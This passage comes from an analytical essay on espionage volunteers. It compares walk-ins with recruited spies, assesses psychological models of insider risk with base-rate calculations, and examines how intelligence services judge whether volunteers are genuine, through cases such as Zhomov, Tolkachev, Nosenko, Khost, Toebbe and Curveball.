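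An insider who volunteers also chooses when to begin. Hanssen sent his letter to the KGB nine days after starting a new job in New York as a supervisor in counterintelligence against the Soviets. A recruiter who had been cultivating him might have asked him to spy years too early, or lost touch with him when he moved.

A volunteer's third advantage is that no foreign officer has to cultivate him. Before a recruit agrees to spy, he may have had months of lunches and conversations with an officer whom counterintelligence is already following. Hanssen mailed his offer to a Soviet official's home and, according to Cherkashin, hid his name from the KGB. Ames, by contrast, had an approved reason to talk to Soviets, because from 1984 part of his job was to meet a Soviet official in Washington and assess him as a possible source.

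This advantage probably matters most at the start. It doesn't seem to have made the famous volunteers last longer than the famous recruits. Among the recruits, Chin spied for 33 years, Montes for about 17 and Conrad for up to 13. Among the four volunteers, Walker had the longest unbroken run, at 18 years, while Ames lasted nine and Fuchs about eight. Once spies are working, their money, family or colleagues can give them away, whether they volunteered or were recruited.

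### Spies whom volunteers recruited

Walker's case also shows why it is hard to compare volunteers with recruits. After he left the Navy in 1976, most of what he sent the KGB came from people he had recruited. Whitworth photographed cipher material and messages at several posts, and Walker's son Michael copied more than 1,500 documents on an aircraft carrier. The KGB did not want this help. At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's Soviet contact denounced him for recruiting Whitworth, and Walker promised to bring in nobody else but later broke the promise. The American studies count his ring as one volunteer and three recruits, although none of the three would have spied for Moscow without his offer.

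The effect is visible in Herbig and Wiskoff's list of the most "successful" American spies. They based the list on how long each spy had lasted and how much damage the public thought he had done. They name 14 people and add the other members of the Walker and Conrad rings. At least seven of the 14 volunteered: Ames, Hanssen, Walker, Christopher Boyce, Andrew Daulton Lee, Earl Pitts of the FBI and Ronald Pelton, a former employee of the National Security Agency. Jeffrey Carney, James Hall and Jonathan Pollard are usually regarded as volunteers too. The rings add eight recruits to the list, three of them Walker's.

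| How the leading spies are counted | Volunteers' share | Share among all who passed information |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 people named individually | 10 of 14 (71%) | 53% |
| With eight other ring members | 10 of 22 (45%) | 53% |
| With Walker's three recruits credited to his offer | 13 of 22 (59%) | 56% |

Volunteers are clearly over-represented among the best-known spies. They are slightly under-represented once ring members are included, but if Walker's recruits are credited to him, the volunteers' share is about the same as among all the spies who delivered. The list is based partly on fame, and a different list could easily shift these percentages by ten points.

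The claim that the most damaging spies were volunteers therefore holds best for individual Americans inside the intelligence agencies in the later Cold War. Ames, Hanssen, Pitts and Pelton all volunteered, and the KGB would have lost all four if it had turned volunteers away. The claim is much weaker for damaging spies in general. Volunteers began a large part of the most serious espionage, but probably not much more than their share of all espionage. Services that could wait a decade for a recruit to rise got Philby, Chin and Montes.

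## How insiders come to offer their services

Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. Aldrich Ames had run his branch for a year and a half before he approached the Soviets, and Robert Hanssen had been in the FBI for three years before he did. Having secrets to sell therefore doesn't explain why someone offers them. Something usually changes after future spies take the job, and several psychologists and psychiatrists have tried to work out what.

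### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a path with four steps: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviour and a poor response by the organisation. Shaw and Sellers took the term "critical path" from business and medicine, where it means mapping a process to find its most vulnerable points. They argue that an employee becomes more likely to harm his employer through spying, sabotage or violence as these factors build up. Good management or a change in his circumstances can take him off the path at any stage.

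The predispositions a person brings to the job include psychiatric or medical disorders that affect judgment, trouble getting on with other people, a history of breaking rules, and ties to criminals or to an adversary. John Walker joined the armed forces because a judge gave him the choice of enlisting or going to jail for burgling a petrol station. Two generations of Hanssen's family had been involved in police corruption, which he said "really lowered the bar" for him. Shaw and Sellers also cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had problems with alcohol. But nine of them drank more while they were spying, so the espionage may have caused some of the drinking.

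Most people with such histories never harm their employers. Shaw and Sellers argue that the few who do have also come under personal, professional or financial stress. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage, said his mother died suddenly and his wife was diagnosed with cancer about a year later. His wife was ill for three years before she died, and he did most of his spying during that time.

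The third step is behaviour that colleagues or managers could notice. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian Navy employee who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. Hanssen broke into his supervisor's computer. Shaw and Sellers also count predispositions that show up during employment, so a man's drinking belongs to the first step before he is hired and the third afterwards.

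The organisation can then make things worse by doing too little or by acting too harshly. The Army ignored a recommendation from Chelsea Manning's supervisor to discharge her and psychological advice not to deploy her. After she had a violent episode and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but left her with access to classified material. At the other extreme, a company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he hacked into its systems, and he said he did it because security staff had humiliated him.

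These four steps apply to recruits as well as volunteers. Shaw and Sellers suggest that intelligence officers could use the same method to judge whether a possible agent would agree to spy. So the model mainly explains how someone becomes willing to spy, and it leaves open whether he will contact a foreign service or wait until one contacts him.

### How well the evidence fits

The most direct evidence about timing comes from an unpublished 2010 analysis by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University, which Shaw and Sellers cite. It found that 78 per cent of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they gave it any information. More than a fifth therefore decided to make contact without any recorded trouble at work. The bad experiences include poor performance reviews, quarrels and a stressful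 working environment, which are common in any large organisation. Without the same figures for colleagues who never spied, it is hard to tell how much these experiences matter.

Herbig and Wiskoff found that only a quarter of known American spies had a recorded personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a failed love affair, in the months before they decided to try espionage. Among volunteers who gave a single motive, nearly a fifth said they had spied because they were disgruntled with their workplace. An appendix to Herbig's 2017 study examines her 209 offenders as a kind of insider threat. She calls the appendix a "viewpoint exercise" and treats crises and triggers as context for espionage, without claiming that they cause it.

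Much of the other evidence for the critical path concerns computer sabotage. Shaw and Sellers report, for example, that dismissed employees carried out more than 80 per cent of the sabotage incidents in one study of critical infrastructure. A dismissed saboteur may want only to do damage, but a spy usually has to keep his job, or at least his access, to have anything more to offer. Findings about saboteurs may therefore not apply well to spies.

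The fourth step is also very easy to satisfy, because Shaw and Sellers count inattention as a poor response, and an organisation that fails to stop a spy has nearly always failed to act on something. In all three historical cases they work through in detail (Manning, the American general Benedict Arnold and Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013), the poor response was mostly inaction.

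The article is also inconsistent about the order of the steps. Early on, it says the factors appear to build up in roughly the order of the model, citing Weaver's analysis. Near the end, it gives that order as an example of a hypothesis researchers could test. A person could easily have a bad manager before he had any other trouble, so it seems safest to treat the path as a useful way to arrange a case history.

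Their boldest claim is that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". The Air Force's study of its own offenders suggests otherwise, since it found them much like their colleagues. People who spied mainly because they had the chance also don't seem to have been pushed into it by years of accumulated trouble.

### Opportunity and the feeling of having no other way out

In *The Psychology of Espionage*, an update of a classified 2003 article, Wilder (2017) names three conditions for espionage: a dysfunctional personality, a state of crisis and ease of opportunity. The first two resemble the predispositions and stressors of the critical path, but Wilder puts more weight on how each worsens the other. Someone who is impulsive or feels entitled to more than he has will tend to lose jobs, fall into debt and quarrel with his family. Each crisis then strengthens his worst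 traits just when he most needs to be steady.

Opportunity is the more useful addition for explaining volunteers. Wilder points out that a spy needs an interested customer as well as access to secrets. An intelligence officer cultivating a recruit may worsen the recruit's crisis to make him easier to persuade. A volunteer's own troubles have to be enough to motivate him without that pressure, and he has to believe he can find a customer. If contacting a foreign service becomes easier, people with weaker reasons may volunteer.

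Wilder limits her account to spies who seem mainly self-interested. She accepts that a few people spy because they feel morally compelled to, and warns that even some self-interested spies won't fit the pattern.

David Charney is a psychiatrist who has interviewed Hanssen and other convicted spies. In an article also called *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney and Irvin (2016) argue that organisations seldom knowingly hire traitors, and more often hire trustworthy people who later find themselves in circumstances where espionage looks reasonable or even attractive. They draw on Project Slammer, a US government study that began with long interviews and psychological tests of 30 imprisoned spies. Those spies tended to think of themselves as special, deserving and badly treated, and to believe that they'd had no other option, or no easier one. Wilder likewise writes that spying seems at the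 time to be a logical way to solve a problem or the only escape from a painful situation.

Charney observed that spies who are angry with their own agency often still think of themselves as patriots and say they never meant to harm their country. This could make it much easier for them to first approach a foreign service. A man who thinks he is getting even with his managers, or selling one batch of documents to pay his debts, doesn't have to see himself as changing sides.

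It's hard to know how many of these insiders felt trapped before they offered their services. Project Slammer's researchers heard the belief that spying was the "only option" from people already in prison, and treated it partly as a rationalisation. Ames told the New York Times after his arrest that he would not have sold the names of Soviet agents, or would have passed them on one by one, if he had known that the KGB would round up all the agents. That may show how little he thought ahead in 1985, or it may be what he preferred to believe by 1994.

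### Nathan Laatsch's offer

The recent case of Nathan Laatsch fits these accounts only partly. Laatsch studied cyber security at university, joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 2019 and worked in its Insider Threat Division. According to *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026), his job included monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted to.

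In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government, offering it classified information. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* quotes the email, in which he called the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing" and said he meant to support the values the United States had once stood for. To prove who he was, he attached photographs of two government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but investigators identified him from other details he had left visible on one of the cards. An undercover FBI agent replied to his email.

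Over the following weeks he copied secrets by hand at his desk and carried the notes out, some in his socks. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in Arlington, Virginia. A week later, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*, he asked for citizenship of the other country because he thought the United States was unlikely to get better in the long run. He was open to other kinds of payment but said he did not need money. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, when he delivered more documents.

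He first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty to trying to give classified* reports that he agreed to recommend a sentence of at least 11 years and prosecutors agreed to recommend no more than 18. The court is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. No foreign government received anything from him. The court papers don't name the country, but news reports identify it as Germany.

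The critical path fits his case poorly, judging from what prosecutors and reporters have made public. They describe no psychiatric disorder, drinking, earlier rule-breaking or suspicious contacts. His stressor was political, whereas Shaw and Sellers list personal, professional and financial ones. It could be called professional because the administration he objected to was also his employer, but that stretches the category. The published accounts also mention no concerning behaviour before the email and no mistake by his managers. Cameras filmed him hiding notes in his socks, but this was part of the crime, not an earlier warning sign. However, prosecutors did not need to describe his private life to charge him, so some of the missing steps may have gone unreported.

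Wilder's third condition fits Laatsch much better. He had access to several collections of classified material, and finding a customer took one email. He also told the recipient that he had "intimate knowledge" of how the DIA monitored its users, so he probably thought he could avoid being caught. Wilder notes that such confidence is common. The CIA officer Harold Nicholson, for example, began spying after Ames's arrest and believed he would be better than Ames at avoiding detection.

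Laatsch's case also shows signs of the search for a way out. Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info* quotes him telling the undercover agent that he did not think it "appropriate or right to do nothing" in his position. His request for citizenship also suggests that he wanted to leave, but he made it only after his first delivery, so it may not have been why he wrote in the first place. He could have resigned, complained through official channels or moved abroad, as other unhappy employees do. None of the three accounts explains very well why he chose to write to a foreign government instead.

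### Why the warning signs predict so little

Plenty of other federal employees presumably disliked the same administration and did not offer secrets. This is the main objection to all three accounts, which are based on looking back at the lives of people who had spied, or done other serious harm, to find what had gone wrong. Wilder acknowledges that this method invites hindsight and confirmation bias, and that many people show the common warning signs but never spy.

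The problem is severe because spying is so rare. Wilder reports 20 espionage arrests in 1984 and 1985, two unusually busy years, and 1,220,678 active top secret clearances in 2015. The figures come from different decades, but they give a sense of scale. If 20 of those clearance holders were spies, a holder picked at random would have about a one in 61,000 chance of being one.

Suppose 10 per cent of clearance holders, or about 122,000 people, go through a divorce, a bereavement or a failed love affair in any period of a few months. If a quarter of the spies had been through such a crisis, as in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, this group would include five of the 20 spies. An agency that investigated everyone in it would still miss the other 15.

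Even a better warning sign would not help nearly enough. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of known spies had shown at least one of the behaviours or conditions listed as concerns in the government's security guidelines. The table below is based on a sign found in 80 per cent of spies and either 10 per cent or 1 per cent of everyone else. It also covers the possibility of ten times as many spies as the arrests suggest.

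| Spies among 1,220,678 clearance holders | Share of innocent people with the sign | Spies with the sign | Innocent people with the sign | People investigated for each spy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 16 | 122,066 | 7,630 |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | 12,207 | 764 |
| 200 | 10% | 160 | 122,048 | 764 |
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 12,205 | 77 |

In the first row, the sign is eight times as common among spies as among other people, which would be an impressive result in most psychological research. Finding the sign in someone raises the chance that they are a spy from one in 61,000 to about one in 7,600. For half of the people with the sign to be spies, it would have to appear in only about one in 76,000 innocent people.

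Herbig and Wiskoff also say that the behaviours in the security guidelines cannot by themselves predict espionage. Better research may not solve the problem, because, as Wilder points out, too few spies have been arrested for a meaningful statistical analysis of who in an organisation will become one. Charney and Irvin describe a 1994 argument by Carson Eoyang that any model built on individual psychology will both flag innocent people and miss guilty ones. Eoyang discussed the alternative of identifying the situations in which espionage is most likely and changing procedures to prevent it. This works even against a person whose troubles nobody has noticed.

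### Using the models to direct help

Shaw and Sellers largely accept the objection. They write that the science of judging security risks is in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established. They want investigators to use the critical path to assess employees who have already come to their attention and to decide which cases to look at first.

This reply has some force because it changes the starting odds. If one in 100 of the people already under review is a real threat, then someone who shows a sign eight times as common among real threats as among the others has about a one in 13 chance of being a threat. That is a good reason to look at that person sooner. But Shaw and Sellers also suggest giving employees a total risk score and using the method to monitor whole groups with sensitive duties. Few people in such a group would be spies, so the problem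 of false alarms would return.

Offering help is easier to justify than investigating. A recently bereaved employee may benefit from time off or counselling even if he would never have spied, so a false alarm does little harm. Treating him as a suspect could give him a new grievance, and according to Shaw and Sellers, clumsy interviews and abrupt dismissals can push people towards the harm that managers fear.

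Colleagues are often best placed to notice that someone needs help. Herbig and Wiskoff found that colleagues' reports had led to the arrest of some spies, while reluctance to report had allowed others to continue. Formal screening did worse. At least six Americans passed it and kept their clearances while spying. People may be more willing to speak up if they expect a colleague to get support rather than an interrogation.

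It is very hard to establish whether such help prevents espionage. Wilder notes that organisations have trouble detecting and measuring their successes. An employee who would have contacted a foreign embassy if a manager had not dealt with his problems looks exactly like one who would never have done so.

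## Testing whether a volunteer is genuine

An intelligence service wants evidence of a volunteer's bona fides, meaning that he is who he says he is and that no adversary controls him. Nathan Laatsch photographed his identity cards to try to prove who he was, but a careful service would have wanted more, since a man with genuine cards may still be working for an adversary. Services are especially wary of a dangle, a false volunteer whom an adversary sends in the hope that the service will take him on as a source.

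### What an adversary gains

During the Cold War the KGB regularly sent fake volunteers, called dangles, to the Americans in Moscow. According to Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003), a case study for the CIA's journal, the KGB wanted to identify CIA officers so that the Soviet government could expel them, and to learn how the agency operated.

Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer, achieved much more. By 1987 the CIA was trying to find out why it had lost so many Soviet agents in the previous two years. Aldrich Ames had betrayed them, and the KGB wanted to stop the agency from looking for a traitor. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) reconstructs what followed from public sources, which sometimes conflict. Zhomov supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. In May 1987, on a night train to Leningrad, he gave the CIA's station chief documents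 and an offer to spy. He later supplied an accurate list of the lost agents and claimed that brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work had exposed them.

Zhomov also warned that the KGB was about to send a wave of dangles, which it then did. The CIA knew these men were false but ran them anyway, because refusing them might have cast suspicion on Zhomov. Running them took up most of the Moscow station's time. The agency paid Zhomov, and in 1989 his reports apparently led it to discard information from a genuine Russian volunteer. In July 1990 the CIA tried to smuggle Zhomov out through Estonia on an altered American passport. He never arrived in Helsinki, and the KGB had learned an escape route.

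A false source can also get close enough to kill, as Humam al-Balawi did at a CIA base in Afghanistan in 2009.

### Four tests and their weaknesses

The best protection against a dangle is probably a spy inside the service that sent him, though that spy may be false too. Zhomov did some of his damage by posing as this kind of source. A service with no such spy has to judge the volunteer by his identity, access and information, and by the consistency of his story.

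Checking a volunteer's identity mainly catches impostors, and an adversary that can send real officers has little need to send impostors. Zhomov, for example, had served in the KGB for ten years. It can also be too much to expect a genuine volunteer to identify himself, since he may be risking his life by writing down his name.

The service asks whether someone in the volunteer's job could have obtained what he is offering. KGB dangles usually claimed only occasional access to the most interesting secrets, because the KGB feared that anyone who knew more might really defect. In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber found no case among those he studied in which the KGB had dangled one of its own staff officers. Many of his colleagues came to assume that it never would, which counted in Zhomov's favour. Orleans thinks that Ames, who had coached the KGB on improving its dangles, probably told it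 about this assumption. If so, the CIA could no longer rely on the assumption to judge whether a volunteer was genuine.

The information a volunteer provides is usually the most persuasive evidence that they are genuine. Ideally the service can check it against other sources, and revealing it would harm the adversary too much to be a deliberate ploy. Few facts meet both requirements, because those a service can confirm are often ones it already partly knows, and revealing them does the adversary less harm. Zhomov's list of lost agents was accurate, but the KGB had already arrested everyone on it. The service also has to estimate how much an adversary would sacrifice, and it is most likely to underestimate this when the adversary has something very important to protect.

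A volunteer's consistency takes the longest to judge. Zhomov told the CIA that his marriage was failing, but a KGB defector who knew him said he was happily married. Zhomov answered test questions vaguely and said he was saving his best material until he reached America, yet he never asked when he could leave. Even so, the few people at headquarters who knew about the case disagreed about him. By April 1990 they were holding informal votes after each exchange with him, and in only about half of those votes did a majority think he was genuine.

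Some warning signs also appear in genuine cases. Zhomov arrived with a complete plan for secret communication, which the KGB's own foreign intelligence officers would have treated as a sign of a dangle. Adolf Tolkachev, one of the best agents the CIA ever had in Moscow, did the same.

### Good volunteers turned away

In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station, asked in English whether he was American, and left a note on his car seat proposing a meeting. In Royden's account, CIA headquarters decided not to reply. The note gave no name and no sign that the writer knew any secrets. The station had other operations to protect, and Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, was due to visit. Tolkachev came back twice in February and again in May, when he banged on the chief's car, but nobody answered him.

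In December Tolkachev sent a letter through another American, this time with two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Headquarters tentatively agreed to contact him but changed its mind in January 1978. The Soviets had just expelled an American official, and the CIA had been forced to send two of its officers home the year before. Its experts also thought that the two pages, though very interesting, were unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and the CIA apparently would not risk contact for less. To meet that standard, Tolkachev would have had to hand over his most damaging secrets before he knew who was reading them.

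In his next note, he wrote that he was afraid to say much about himself, and that the Americans were afraid to contact him without knowing more. He gave all but two digits of his telephone number, then stood at a bus stop holding two pieces of plywood with the missing digits on them while the new station chief's wife drove past. By then the Pentagon had told the CIA it was strongly interested in Soviet aircraft electronics, and headquarters let the station call him.

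The CIA first spoke to him in March 1978, 14 months after his first note, and met him on New Year's Day 1979. Military officials said a few months later that his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. He went on spying until the KGB arrested him in 1985, and the Soviets executed him the following year.

Royden thinks the CIA had good reasons for its caution, and each refusal looks defensible by itself. But the case went ahead only because Tolkachev kept trying. If he had given up after the second note, the agency would never have known what it had lost. A service that accepts a dangle often finds out eventually, but it rarely learns that someone it turned away was genuine. It may therefore think it loses very little by being cautious.

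The British did find out about one such mistake, because the Americans accepted the man. Fritz Kolbe, an anti-Nazi official in the German Foreign Office, reached Bern as a courier in August 1943. According to Quibble's CIA case history, *Alias George Wood*, three people at the British legation turned away a friend who had come on Kolbe's behalf. The friend knew the British minister only slightly, and the only document he showed them was a mimeographed sheet that looked like a German telegram. The next morning the friend took 16 telegrams to the Americans, who met Kolbe a day later and questioned him for four hours.

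Allen Dulles, who ran the American intelligence office in Bern, soon believed Kolbe was genuine, but officials in London and Washington feared a trick. If the Allies encoded the telegrams word for word to send them home, German codebreakers could look for the known text in the coded messages and use it to break the code. Paraphrasing the telegrams first reduced this danger, whether or not Kolbe was genuine.

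The British also thought the documents were probably authentic but meant to prepare the way for some grand deception, which would make them "genuine fakes". This suspicion was much harder to answer, because better documents would only suggest a bigger deception. That December Kolbe brought more than 200 documents, one of which revealed that the Germans had a new source in Ankara called Cicero. This was Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet, and it is hard to imagine a deception for which the Germans would have given him away. Dulles cabled that he would stake his reputation on the documents, but American military intelligence was still looking for the deception in March.

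British intelligence eventually called Kolbe the best agent of the war, and *A Time to Act* (Bradsher, 2002) quotes a similar verdict from Dulles. But for months after Kolbe's first visit, the Allies used his reports only for counterintelligence.

### Nosenko's confinement

The CIA accepted Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, but then disbelieved him for years. He contacted the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected early in 1964. He said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had played no part in the killing. The CIA confined him in April 1964 and began hostile interrogation. The CIA's *Yuriy Ivanovich Nosenko*, a short official summary, says he did not have complete freedom until 1969.

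Heuer (1987), in the CIA journal article *Nosenko*, examines how experienced officers came to distrust the defector Nosenko. The KGB had recently turned out to have spies high in British and West German intelligence, and an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko seemed to fit that prediction. Heuer points out that an adversary's motive and opportunity for a deception show only that it could have attempted one.

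Nosenko's interrogators then looked for inconsistencies and filled an 835-page report with them. Some came from his own lies. He exaggerated his responsibilities, and he gave three different dates for joining the KGB, partly to hide that he had failed an exam in Marxism-Leninism. Heuer notes that the KGB would surely have made a false defector learn the date he joined. The CIA created other inconsistencies by misunderstanding him. In 1962 its officers took his description of a code-machine repairman to mean a garage mechanic, and when he corrected the error two years later, they accused him of changing his story.

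In 1967 Bruce Solie, a CIA security officer, began questioning Nosenko in a friendly way to find out what he knew. Nosenko's information proved valuable. In three of the most important cases that both he and Golitsyn had reported, Nosenko's more detailed account helped stop the KGB operations. The CIA accepted him as genuine, but in a book reviewed by The Washington Times (2007), Tennant Bagley, who had submitted the long report against him, still argued that he was a plant.

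Heuer also cites the argument that the KGB would hardly have risked putting one of its own officers in contact with the enemy. The KGB did so with Zhomov, who boarded the Leningrad train a few months before Heuer's article appeared in autumn 1987. His case weakens the argument only somewhat, because he stayed in Moscow, where the KGB could control him, while Nosenko met the Americans in Switzerland and could easily have stayed there. The value of Nosenko's leads is better evidence that he was genuine.

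The mistake about Nosenko also led CIA officers to suspect sources who supported his story, and the search for a traitor damaged the careers of several innocent colleagues. An internal CIA study records that the agency's inspector general criticised its Soviet division in 1968 for "excessive pessimism". According to Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, the reaction then went too far the other way, and officers refused to believe that an adversary could control their sources.

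### The bombing at Khost

Al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, drew the attention of American intelligence by writing angry attacks on the West online. In an interview published by KNAU (2011), the journalist Joby Warrick says Jordanian officers raided al-Balawi's home in January 2009 and interrogated him for three days. According to Brookings' *The Remarkable Case of the Triple Agent and the Bombing in Khost*, they wanted to turn him into a spy inside al-Qaeda.

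He counts as a recruit rather than a simple walk-in. Global Village Space says that he volunteered to spy while he was in Amman, and he may well have made the offer himself, but he made it after a service looking for a spy had arrested him. He came to the CIA through the Jordanians rather than by walking into an American embassy, and a Jordanian officer whom the agency trusted vouched for him. He was not quite a dangle either, since nothing suggests that al-Qaeda arranged for the Jordanians to arrest him.

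The Jordanians sent him to Pakistan, where he spent months supplying information about al-Qaeda. The CIA independently verified some of it and confirmed his access to extremists, according to a message from its director, Leon Panetta, reproduced in Washingtonian's *CIA Releases Report on Deadly Afghanistan Bombing* (2010). In December 2009 he went to the CIA base at Khost to meet the agency's officers. The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan* describes this as his first meeting with them. He set off a bomb, killing seven CIA employees and contractors.

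The Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry finds ‘systemic breakdowns’ in Afghan bombing that killed agents* reports that another Jordanian officer had warned a CIA colleague 25 days earlier that al-Balawi might be a double agent, but the colleague did not pass the warning on. The CIA did not want the base's Afghan guards to search him, and a group came out to welcome him. CIA security officers were about to search him when he detonated the bomb.

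Al-Balawi passed the tests of access and information because he had real access. More months of good reporting might not have exposed him, since a man planning a single attack has good reason to behave well until he carries it out. A search at the gate would have protected people without anyone having to decide whether he was honest.

### Weighing the two errors

The same test can reject genuine volunteers and accept dangles. Suppose that 1,000 people volunteer, 20 per cent of them are dangles, and a test passes 70 per cent of genuine volunteers and 20 per cent of dangles. It would pass 560 genuine volunteers and 40 dangles, and reject the other 240 genuine volunteers. About 7 per cent of those who pass (40 out of 600) would be dangles.

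Of the 400 people who fail the test, 160 are dangles and 240 are genuine volunteers. In 1971, Gerber reviewed the volunteers whom James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, had condemned as plants, and similarly found that most had probably been genuine.

Whether to accept someone also depends on the harm each mistake would do. A service that wants to minimise the expected harm should accept a volunteer if

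chance he is a dangle × harm from accepting a dangle < chance he is genuine × harm from refusing a genuine volunteer.

The last column of the table gives the point at which the decision changes. In the first row, accepting is better unless a dangle would do more than 14 times as much harm as losing a genuine volunteer.

| Share of dangles | Test result | Genuine | Dangles | Chance of a dangle | Accept if a dangle's relative harm is below |
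|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Pass | 560 | 40 | 7% | 14 |
| 20% | Fail | 240 | 160 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | Pass | 350 | 100 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 50% | Fail | 150 | 400 | 73% | 0.4 |

Suppose accepting a dangle does five times as much harm as refusing a genuine volunteer. If 20 per cent of volunteers are dangles, the service should accept those who pass the test and refuse the rest. If half are dangles, it should refuse everyone, including the 350 genuine volunteers who passed. An adversary can therefore keep genuine volunteers out by sending more dangles. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and 20 per cent of volunteers are dangles, the service should accept even those who fail.

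The CIA's changes of mind about Tolkachev fit this reasoning. The expulsion in January 1978 made another mistake in Moscow more damaging, and the Pentagon's memo the next month made refusing him a bigger loss, but neither changed the chance that he was a dangle.

A service can also reduce the harm a dangle could do. The CIA first sent Tolkachev instructions through a hiding place near his flat, so no officer had to meet him. Gerber and Redmond reasoned that Zhomov would be useful even if he was a false source, because his lies would show what the KGB wanted to hide. They seem to have underestimated what they would lose by running him.

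Repeating the test helps if the results are independent. If 20 per cent of volunteers were dangles to begin with, only 2 per cent of those who passed twice would be dangles. But an adversary who prepares a dangle for one test will usually prepare him for the next, so a second pass may add very little. Real services also don't know the share of dangles or the error rates. The example also leaves out volunteers who invent their information without being controlled by anyone.

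### The volunteer's own doubts

Volunteers also have to test the people who answer them. In April 2020, Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy nuclear engineer, mailed a foreign government a package containing a sample of secret information about naval reactors and instructions for secretly buying more, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Spouse Arrested on Espionage-Related Charges*. That December, the foreign government gave the package to the FBI's representative in its country, according to ClearanceJobs' *FBI Busts U.S. Navy Nuclear Scientist and Spouse* (2021). An undercover FBI agent then began writing to Toebbe.

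Toebbe worried that someone might be watching any drop site his contact chose, and he asked for proof. CBS News' *Navy nuclear engineer and wife arrested for trying to sell submarine secrets* reports that he wanted his contact to place a sign on the grounds of the country's embassy in Washington, where he could see it over a holiday weekend. The signal appeared, and Nukewatch's *Navy nuclear engineer and his wife charged* reports that this and the money he received helped persuade him to trust the agent. He then left memory cards at drop sites, with one card hidden in a peanut butter sandwich. In October 2021, FBI agent Justin Van Tromp set out the case against Toebbe and his wife, Diana, in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2021).

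Toebbe's test was fairly good, because the FBI could not easily have used the embassy without permission. But the signal proved only that the embassy was helping whoever wrote to him. The Week's *FBI sting to catch Navy spy was apparently aided* suggests that the country was cooperating with the United States. The money was even weaker evidence, since the FBI had good reason to spend it on catching him.

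Trusting the wrong person can send a volunteer to prison or to his death, while a service may only have an officer expelled. Tolkachev reduced this risk by looking for cars with American number plates and handing over most of his notes himself, so he at least knew whom he had approached. He still couldn't be sure who would reply. The CIA officer who telephoned him used the name Nikolay, which Tolkachev had suggested in his latest note. This showed that the caller had read the note, but a KGB officer who had got hold of it could have used the same name.

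## Volunteers who invent, exaggerate or imagine secrets

Even a volunteer whom no adversary controls may have nothing worth buying, or may harm the service that takes him on. A fabricator invents information and passes it off as real, usually for money or some other benefit. A self-promoter has had real access to secrets but exaggerates it. A deluded volunteer believes things that are not true. An incompetent volunteer may have good material but gets himself caught. One person can fit more than one of these descriptions.

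Distinguishing fabricators, self-promoters and deluded volunteers helps because a check that catches one type can miss another. A fabricator may contradict himself under questioning, but a deluded man may give the same honest answer every time. A stolen document proves that a self-promoter once had access, but not that he can get more.

### Curveball's mobile weapons plants

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi whom American officials knew by the code name Curveball, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for political asylum. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how he told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. He barely counts as a volunteer, because asylum seekers had to talk to officials, but he seems to have brought himself to the BND's attention.

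The BND shared his reports with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in spring 2000, and the DIA passed them to the CIA. Only one American, a DIA official, met him before the war. That official worried that the informant might be an alcoholic and was not sure he was who he said he was. The BND would not let the CIA question him or read the original transcripts. CIA officers had to rely on English translations of German translations of what he had said in English and Arabic.

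The official American estimate in October 2002 was that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas assessments in the late 1990s had been only that it could have them. A later inquiry, quoted on the website 911plus, found that the mobile plants were instrumental in raising the estimate of the threat, and that the evidence for them came mainly from Curveball.

Several people doubted Curveball before the invasion. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German official in Washington privately warned him about Curveball that autumn. The official later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had only pointed out that nobody could verify the claims. Drumheller's aide Margaret Henoch also raised concerns. The analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, criticised their colleagues for questioning Curveball, and a meeting to settle the matter ended in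 deadlock.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the plants to the United Nations Security Council and said that other sources had corroborated the eyewitness account. Drumheller said he had warned George Tenet, the CIA's director, by phone the night before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an officer told the inquiry that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet remembered only that he had asked for a phone number, and both he and his deputy denied knowing about the doubts at the time.

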